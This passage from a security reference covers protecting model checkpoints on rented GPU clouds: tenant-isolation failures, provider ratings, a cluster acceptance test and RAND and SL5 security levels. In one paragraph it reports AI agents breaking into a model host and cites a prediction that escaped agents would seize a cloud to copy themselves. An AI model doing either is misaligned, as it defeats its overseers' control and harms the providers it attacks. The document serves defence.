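Their network findings also matter for storage. On one cluster, a wrong setting on the network linking the GPUs let them list 532 machine names and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. They stopped there and told the provider. On another, their four servers couldn't run a basic connection test with each other but could find 80 machines on the network. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its usual set-up. One of that provider's keys also gave root access to every server, and so to any unencrypted checkpoints on them.

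Some servers have a network card that is itself a small computer. Providers use it to enforce the separation between tenants and sometimes to speed up storage traffic. On at least one server, the tenant could reach the card's processor through a path that should have been closed. Reinstalling the server doesn't clean the card, so a previous tenant's changes to it could survive. A provider should reinstall both the server and the card before giving the server to another tenant.

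### Limits of the findings, and the replies

Nanos and colleagues describe individual cases but don't count how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so the "most" in the title is hard to check. They also don't name the providers with the serious faults, so a customer can't tell whether its provider was among them. The sample may not be typical either. Providers knew who was getting the clusters, which could have led them to take extra care or, as in the rushed case, to skip steps.

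SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest as well. It sells research and consulting on the same market and invites licensing and partnership proposals for its provider ratings. Alarming findings also attract readers. However, the faults it reports are specific and ordinary, and one software company involved has confirmed part of the account.

That company is vCluster. In the most serious case, the provider was using vCluster's free software to give each tenant its own control system. *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (vCluster, 2026) blames the provider for letting tenants share servers, although vCluster's documentation recommends separate ones for unrelated customers. Nanos and colleagues had also written that the set-up went against vCluster's guidance, so the two accounts agree on the cause. vCluster sells products for separating tenants, which gives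 it a reason to recommend them. But it is right that giving each tenant its own control system doesn't stop someone from escaping a container on a server that two tenants share.

In April 2026, another provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence about network endpoints that testers had been able to see in an earlier test, because it might damage the brand. The team also said that engineers had fixed the problem by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the date of the test. Customers can't count on a provider to volunteer its past faults, so the contract's notice term should also cover faults that exposed only metadata.

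The findings apply less directly to the largest developers. Nanos and colleagues write that frontier laboratories rent bare-metal clusters, insist on "zero-trust policies" (which treat no user or machine as safe by default) and generally limit the operator to read-only access to their systems. CoreWeave's bare-metal contract with OpenAI fits this description. Renting whole servers removes the risk from containers that share a server, but not the risks from shared storage, a badly separated network or a dashboard that shows too much. Read-only access is also enough to steal checkpoints if it extends to the folder that holds them.

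### The ClusterMAX ratings and two public warnings

SemiAnalysis published its new provider ratings, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), on 23 September 2026. The ratings cover 77 providers, only 19 of which received a medal.

| Rating | Providers |
| --- | --- |
| Platinum | CoreWeave, Nebius |
| Gold | Google Cloud, Oracle |
| Silver | Azure, Lambda, Firmus, TensorWave, GMI |
| Bronze | Crusoe and others |
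| Participation ribbon, for doing the bare minimum | 15 providers |

A high rating doesn't mean that a provider's storage passed an isolation test. Security is one of SemiAnalysis's ten criteria, which also include price and availability, and the ratings compare providers with each other, not with a fixed standard. Results can also differ within one company. In the August article, Azure passed some version checks but failed others on its NVIDIA driver. The ratings are for managed clusters, whereas frontier developers tend to rent bare metal. The ratings are a reasonable way to choose which providers to talk to, but they don't replace testing the cluster on offer.

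In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, wrote on X that "neoclouds have limited cybersecurity". He predicted that the next AI agents to escape control would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. His concern was mainly stolen computing power, though agents would also need their own weights to run copies of themselves. According to Asianet Newsable, the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks replied with an offer to help, and both CoreWeave and Nebius describe security measures they already have.

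In November, Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote that some "top" neoclouds he had spoken to lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security. He had found only one provider he would trust with customers' work, according to *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026). Prior infers that this provider was Nebius, which had announced Databricks as a customer. Both men offered informed opinions, but neither published evidence that an outsider could check.

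### A provider that is also a rival

A provider may compete with its tenant. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI makes Grok, a competitor of Claude. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, according to its prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The payments come to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

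Anthropic and SpaceX share at least one site, Colossus II. Anthropic has some capacity there, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 there in May, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic also has the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs.

The published accounts of the lease cover price, capacity and exit but not storage terms, so outsiders don't know who runs the storage, who holds the keys or whether SpaceX's staff can reach Anthropic's files. It also isn't clear that Anthropic keeps checkpoints there. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) linked the first deal to higher usage limits for Claude's customers, which suggests the capacity is for running finished models. A site used that way would still need the weights, but not the optimizer state. Runtime's *Anthropic's desperate search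 for compute* noted that it was unclear how much operational control Anthropic had over Colossus 1.

Unlike most thieves, a cloud provider that builds rival models already has the GPUs and engineers to use a stolen checkpoint. It can also learn from metadata that a non-competing provider would ignore, such as signs of how large the next Claude model is.

On the other hand, SpaceX has a lot to lose. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, a single customer, reportedly Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a theft came to light, SpaceX could lose that income and be sued. This is a strong reason to doubt that SpaceX would steal weights as company policy, but a weaker reason to doubt that one employee would do so to help the Grok team if they didn't expect to be caught.

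If a cloud provider builds competing models, the contract should bar the people who build them from accessing the tenant's storage and monitoring data. It should also require a waiting period before staff move between model development and jobs with access to that data. The same rules should apply to AI agents that the provider uses to run its data centres. An outside auditor can check who had access, but client-side encryption gives better protection because it doesn't depend on the provider's staff following the rules.

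Exit terms also matter more when the provider is a rival. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can leave with 90 days' written notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that the agreements could therefore end from late April and late June. No cancellation notice was publicly known by mid-November. The unencrypted checkpoint in the earlier deletion example stayed recoverable for 97 days, so its backups would outlast the notice period even if it were deleted the day notice was given.

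Like SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the computing capacity itself and partners supply the site, power and day-to-day operation. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes it as a way to depend less on competitors. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $86 billion of NVIDIA chips from the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These smaller companies have less use for a stolen model, but a developer still has to check how well they separate their tenants.

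### An acceptance test for a new cluster

An acceptance test is a set of checks that a cluster must pass before the developer stores real checkpoints on it. vCluster suggests checking shared servers, shared GPUs, control software, networks, patching, monitoring and reused machines. Its list has no separate entry for storage permissions, so a developer needs to add a check for them.

The developer runs the test with two accounts it controls, A and B. The provider must set them up as unrelated customers on the same storage system, because two accounts in one organisation may have permission to share files. The developer creates marker files in account A, with distinctive names and random text instead of real model data, then tries to find or read them from account B.

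The provider should agree in writing to the test methods, the time and the systems in scope. If the testers come across another customer's information, they should stop, record only what they need to describe the fault, and report it.

| Check | What the team does | Result needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | A shares one marker with B on purpose and keeps the rest private | B can read the shared marker and no other |
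| File system | B looks for A's volume and markers, first as an ordinary user and then as root | B sees neither names nor contents |
| Network | B tries to contact A's storage addresses and the provider's management systems | No connection |
| Dashboards | A writes a file of an unusual size, such as 137 GB, and B looks for it in its monitoring data | B sees only its own figures |
| Object store | B requests one of A's markers by its exact name | The service refuses |
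| Snapshots and backups | A deletes a marker, and both accounts try to recover it | B never can, and A no longer can after the agreed date |
| Reused server | A leaves a marker on a local disk and returns the server, which the provider then assigns to B | B finds no trace of it |
| Operator access | A storage administrator tries to read a marker that A encrypted on its own machine | The administrator gets only encrypted data, and A receives a log entry |

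The control check comes first because a failed connection can look like good security. If B can't read even the file that A shared with it, something is broken and the other refusals are weak evidence of security. For the reused server, the team should compare serial numbers, since the provider might have assigned B a different machine.

The team should record whether B saw nothing, saw metadata or read contents. If B can read a private marker, the developer shouldn't put any checkpoint on the system until the provider has fixed the fault and the team has repeated the whole test. If B sees only names or sizes, the fault is less urgent, but the provider should still fix it before the first real save.

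The file-system and network checks are worth running from every server, because a mistake may affect only a few. If 3 of 1,000 servers have the wrong settings, a test from 50 servers chosen at random has only about a 14% chance of including at least one of the three. A script can run these checks in parallel, and the developer can rerun it whenever the provider replaces servers or upgrades the storage.

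Passing every test is only weak evidence that the data is protected from the provider's own staff, who may have routes to it that no tenant can see, or from flaws that nobody has found yet. The encrypted marker partly fills this gap, as long as the real checkpoints use the same encryption.

The contract should start payment only when the cluster passes its checks. At the assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 idle GPUs cost $480,000 a day, and a developer that is already paying for them will be tempted to overlook a failed check.

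## Judging which security level the storage can reach

A cluster can pass every acceptance test and still be too weak to stop the attackers a developer worries about most. RAND's security levels help here because each has a benchmark that lists the minimum measures a system would need to reach that level. Many of those measures apply directly to stored checkpoints.

The benchmarks draw on interviews with about 30 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier developers. RAND expects to correct the benchmarks and calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a developer that misses one isn't breaking a law. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over the details of SL3. A grade of SL3 is better founded than a grade of SL4, because the experts disagreed far more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every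 attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

### What RAND asks of stored weights

Each level in the table also includes the measures of the levels below it. The numbers are RAND's own examples.

| Subject | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies | A few centrally managed locations, and researchers can't add more | Only in protected set-ups, physically separate from other systems | Only in a fully isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices |
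| Access | At most 20 people can make copies, and no outside service can reach the weights | No one or two people can reach the hardware without further approval | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Encryption | 256-bit, as at SL2 | Confidential computing where available, running only audited and signed code | The same, or weights that never leave the special devices |
| Keys | In a key management system, on machines no other organisation uses | Created and kept inside the protected hardware | No way to recover a lost key |
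| Isolation | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data | At least a separate room, with a few tightly defined connections | Outside connections only where the running product needs them |
| Egress | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for staff who run their own code on them | 5% a year over all connections together, enforced by hardware | 50 GB a month by any route, including disks and paper |
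| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

The SL3 rules on access will probably be the hardest for ordinary checkpoint storage to meet. Even authorised staff are not allowed to read the weights directly. They can use functions that the security team has checked, run their own code where the output is limited, or work freely on an isolated machine that nothing can leave. A checkpoint folder that a researcher's account can open breaks this rule. RAND acknowledges that much of the software for debugging and studying models breaks it too. To comply, a developer could give its evaluation team a service that loads the checkpoint and returns only test results, instead of access to the folder.

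One suggestion for SL3 is to limit egress to 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 such accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, which is more than a full 4-bit copy of the assumed trillion-parameter model (0.5 TB) and far above the 1% limit. A developer should therefore set the total first and then divide it among researchers.

The SL4 limit is very tight. RAND recommends calculating it from the 4-bit size, and 5% of 0.5 TB is 25 GB a year, or about 6 kbit/s on average. The 10 Mbit/s limit used in earlier examples is about 1,600 times higher. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

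Two of the rules about encryption keys conflict with the purpose of a checkpoint. At SL4, the key is supposed to exist only inside the protected hardware that created it, so if that hardware fails, no other machine can restore the checkpoint. RAND describes the hardware as running a finished model and returning its answers, which may explain why the benchmark doesn't deal with restarts. A training run needs a version of the rule that lets approved machines pass the key to one another. The SL5 rule against recovering keys also prevents the developer from keeping a separate key backup, which protects against losing every checkpoint at once. At SL5, the developer would therefore accept a higher risk of losing the run in exchange for a lower risk of theft.

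### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, hosts the group. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a technical standard and a roadmap as the group's main products.

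The group published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as a preliminary draft that covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips. They wrote it as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and plan to fill in the rest from existing government standards. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

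The design puts one protected network inside another. The outer one, called the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can span several buildings if encrypted links join them. Each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

It contains Weight Enclaves, isolated zones for every system that works directly with the weights, including training. (A Weight Enclave can fill a building, unlike the hardware enclaves described earlier, which are protected areas within a chip.) Each must fit within one facility, and no network may link two of them directly. Only tested and signed code can run there, so researchers can't log in and experiment. Operations on the weights or their keys need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian with the group's highest clearance.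 Anyone without that clearance, including a supplier's technician, needs an escort throughout the visit.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The draft includes this physical limit because it still works if every alarm fails, provided that the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out. The draft gives no figure and lists the right threshold as an open question.

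### How the draft treats keys and decryption

Sections 3.9 and 3.10 of the draft contain the controls that matter most for a checkpoint. They treat the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does the training) as a secure area of its own and the server around it as untrusted. Applied to a checkpoint, a restore and the next save would go like this:

1. The accelerator proves its identity and its software with a signature from a key built into the chip.
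2. Encrypted shards arrive from storage, and the accelerator blocks the server from the part of its memory that will hold them.
3. The accelerator decrypts the shards with keys from its own protected store, which the server can't read.
4. Training runs, and the accelerators encrypt everything they send to one another.
5. To save, the accelerator encrypts the new state before giving the server access to it.

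The server's memory, the network and the disks would then hold checkpoints only in encrypted form, so even someone with root access to the server couldn't copy a readable one. This is stricter than ordinary client-side encryption, where the server's processor encrypts the checkpoint and briefly holds both the key and the weights.

Section 3.10 requires the accelerator to reject unsigned firmware and unsigned code, but someone who controls the server could still leak the weights by combining approved operations in a particular order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or merging them into larger units that the developer has checked as a whole. Saving a checkpoint needs particular care because it is an approved operation that sends out the entire model. If the server could choose the encryption key, it could have the accelerator encrypt the model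 with a key that a thief has. The approved code therefore needs to determine which key is used.

### What the draft leaves open about checkpoints

The draft has no rules specific to checkpoints. Its control for data at rest covers only where the keys are kept, and leaves the stored files to the government standards that later versions will build on. It doesn't specify how many checkpoints to keep, when to delete them, or how to treat snapshots and backups. It also doesn't specify how a replacement accelerator gets the key to a checkpoint that a failed one wrote, though every long run will need this.

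It is also unclear whether storage that receives only encrypted shards belongs inside the Weight Enclave, but in practice it has to be there. The assumed run sends 12 TB to storage every hour, and any transfer limit low enough to prevent theft would block that. A neocloud that runs one storage system for several buildings would have to split it up.

The one-building rule also makes off-site copies awkward. Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted physical media, so someone would have to carry each replica to another site. A 12 TB checkpoint fits on one large hard drive, so this is practical for a weekly copy but tedious for a daily one. RAND's stricter SL5 benchmark lets a full set of weights leave the isolated network only inside a tamper-proof device designed for AI models, and RAND's experts knew of none in 2024. A developer following both documents would currently have no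 approved way to keep a second copy off-site.

The draft requires developers to isolate outside data and screen it for content designed to corrupt a model, but it doesn't specify whether a checkpoint returning from another site counts as outside data. Either way, it would be sensible to check the checkpoint's shards against signatures made when they were saved.

### Three arrangements graded

The benchmarks make it possible to estimate how high a given storage arrangement can reach. Neither RAND nor the task force has assessed the three below, so the grades are this reference's own reasoning. All three arrangements are assumptions:

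- **Shared storage with provider-managed keys.** One file system serves many tenants, and the provider creates and holds the keys.
- **Dedicated storage with customer-held keys.** The provider runs a file system for this developer alone. The developer holds the wrapping keys elsewhere, and the storage system decrypts.
- **Client-side encryption in a controlled facility.** The training software encrypts each shard inside protected hardware, and the developer's key service releases keys only to machines that pass attestation. The developer controls who enters, and hardware limits the outgoing link.

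In the last two arrangements, researchers have no direct access to the checkpoint folder. The table gives the highest security level whose benchmark each arrangement could meet.

| Control | Shared, provider's keys | Dedicated, customer-held keys | Client-side, controlled facility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies | SL2, as the provider's backups are outside the developer's control | SL3, if the developer also controls snapshots and backups | SL4, if every copy stays inside |
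| Access | SL2, as storage administrators can read everything | SL2, as they still can while a key is in use | SL4, if no outside service can reach the keys |
| Encryption and keys | SL1, as permission to open the file is enough | SL3, as the storage has to request keys from the developer | SL3, as current chips don't resist physical attack |
| Isolation | SL2, as tenants share machines | SL3, with a dedicated network | SL4, with a separate room and few connections |
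| Egress | SL2, which sets no limit | SL3, through the provider's switches | SL4, through hardware the developer controls |
| **Overall** | **SL1** | **SL2** | **SL3** |

Each column's overall grade is the lowest grade in that column. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, since a thief needs only one way in. The same applies to copies, so if an evaluation team keeps a weights-only file on SL1 storage, the model is no safer than that file.

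Shared storage protects checkpoints from amateurs and from anyone who steals a disk. It may well stop many opportunistic professionals too, if the provider has configured it properly, which the SemiAnalysis tests give some reason to doubt. It lacks separate authentication for the key. At SL2, RAND wants encryption to add protection beyond ordinary access permissions, but this system decrypts the file for every account allowed to open it. Someone could argue that a strong login meets this requirement. Even then, the storage would reach only SL2, because SL3 forbids sharing machines with other organisations.

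Dedicated storage also keeps out other tenants, and it locks out the provider once the developer has withdrawn the key and cached copies have expired. It doesn't stop a dishonest storage administrator during the run, which limits it to SL2 because RAND says that no third-party service should have access to the weights at SL3. It's unclear how strictly to read that rule, since the same benchmark accepts a cloud network reserved for sensitive data and so can't exclude every company that hosts the machines. On a looser reading, dedicated storage reaches SL3 if the provider's security is as good as the developer's. Encrypting the checkpoints on the client would remove most of the doubt, provided that the provider's staff don't have root access to the GPU servers.

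Client-side encryption in a controlled facility stops storage administrators, backup operators, support engineers and most criminals. It falls short of SL4 because it lacks hardware that protects the weights from physical attack while the chip is using them. The remaining threats are states that can get a trained person to the machines or tamper with the chips before delivery, and dishonest employees who approve the software that receives the keys. RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", so a lenient assessor might grant SL4 already. But RAND also says the protection should cover physical attacks, and a developer that chose SL4 because it fears states should apply that stricter standard.

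All these grades are upper limits, because a developer can't reach a security level through storage alone. SL3 also calls for a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger, and for screening everyone with access to the weights every six months. SL4 calls for a team of about 100.

### Can a neocloud host high-security training?

Most developers rent their facilities, although it is easiest to imagine a developer controlling a facility it owns. People in the field disagree about whether a neocloud could host training at the higher security levels.

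On the optimistic view, good design can free the developer from having to trust the provider. If the accelerator handles decryption as the draft describes, the provider's administrators see only ciphertext. The provider could still switch the machines off, but it couldn't read the model. As evidence that this can work, Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which even the server's main processor doesn't have to be trusted. Data-centre operators take part in the task force, and the draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of Fluidstack, a neocloud, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

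Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* applies similar ideas to running a finished model. It describes protecting the weights with either an accelerator that has its own protected area or a secure link between the accelerator and a protected area in the server's processor. The service provider must also give guarantees including attestation, memory isolation and restricted operator access, so the design still depends partly on the provider's staff. Training is harder to protect than running a finished model because of its checkpoints.

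The opposing view is that whoever controls the building, the firmware and the repair staff stays on the list regardless of the software. The provider's staff usually receive and install the chips and replace those that fail, so they have many chances to tamper with them. According to the draft, an attacker who can alter an accelerator's firmware can switch off its memory isolation, attestation and encryption. Requiring the manufacturer's signature on firmware helps, but it makes the developer depend on the manufacturer and on everyone who handles the chip on its way to the rack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise treats today's trusted execution environments as insufficient for highly sensitive national security work, and proposes dedicated hardware for guarding weights.

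RAND takes a position between the two. In 2024 it suspected that a cloud provider's standard service couldn't meet the SL4 rules on isolation but that a more "boutique" service might, though it gave few details.

The egress limit shows how unusual such a service would be. At 25 GB a year, a cluster of 1,000 servers could send out 68 MB a day, or 68 KB per server, for monitoring data, error reports and everything else. The provider could no longer run the cluster from a remote control room and would need engineers on site. Under the task force's draft for SL5, every repair technician would also need either the highest clearance or an escort, and something may break several times a day on these clusters.

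On current hardware, storage run by a cloud provider probably can't reach SL4 or above. Attestation and encryption can keep out an administrator who works over the network, which is a large improvement, but vendors of commercial chips don't claim their products can withstand someone who can open the server. A neocloud could plausibly host training at SL3 with bare-metal machines, client-side encryption and no standing access for its staff. For SL4, it would have to give the developer control of physical access, outgoing network links and encryption keys, and its own role would mostly be to supply space, power and spare parts.

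Better chips could change this, but according to the draft, protections of this kind take years to develop and have to be in the design before manufacturing starts. Buildings are also slow to change. The draft's SL5 measures include windowless rooms, shielding against radio signals, double-door entrances and special enclosures for the racks. A provider planning a data centre for 2028 would need to decide on most of these soon. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, thinks the problem is big enough to need a national programme, as he writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

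### What developers claim about their own level

Frontier developers describe some of their protections, but those descriptions are hard to translate into a security level. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the companies' levels weren't public. She estimated that most were between SL2 and SL3, that a few might have begun work on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. Her estimate is informed because she works with these companies, but nobody outside can check it, and it is now about a year and a half old.

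SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 belong to different scales. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 had to protect against, while SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well. A company could therefore have fully met ASL-3 and still fallen short of SL3.

OpenAI's 2024 account of its research systems mentions approval by several people and expiring permissions, both of which appear in the SL3 benchmark. But two matching controls out of several dozen aren't enough to assign a level.

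Both descriptions are the companies' own, not outside assessments of checkpoint storage. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. This suggests that both companies take the higher levels seriously, but it isn't evidence that either has reached one.

The SL3 benchmark describes a convincing outside check, in which a highly skilled external team gets the system's design, its code, an employee's login and enough money for complicated attacks, then tries to reach the weights. A developer could publish the result without revealing its defences. For checkpoints, the published result would need to state the level tested, the date, and whether the test included rented storage, backups and the provider's staff. Unless it states what the test included, a good result might apply only to the servers that run finished models.

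The SL5 draft doesn't yet require such a check for its buildings. The developer's own chief security officer or site manager can certify that a facility meets the physical standard, whereas a government site would need official accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.
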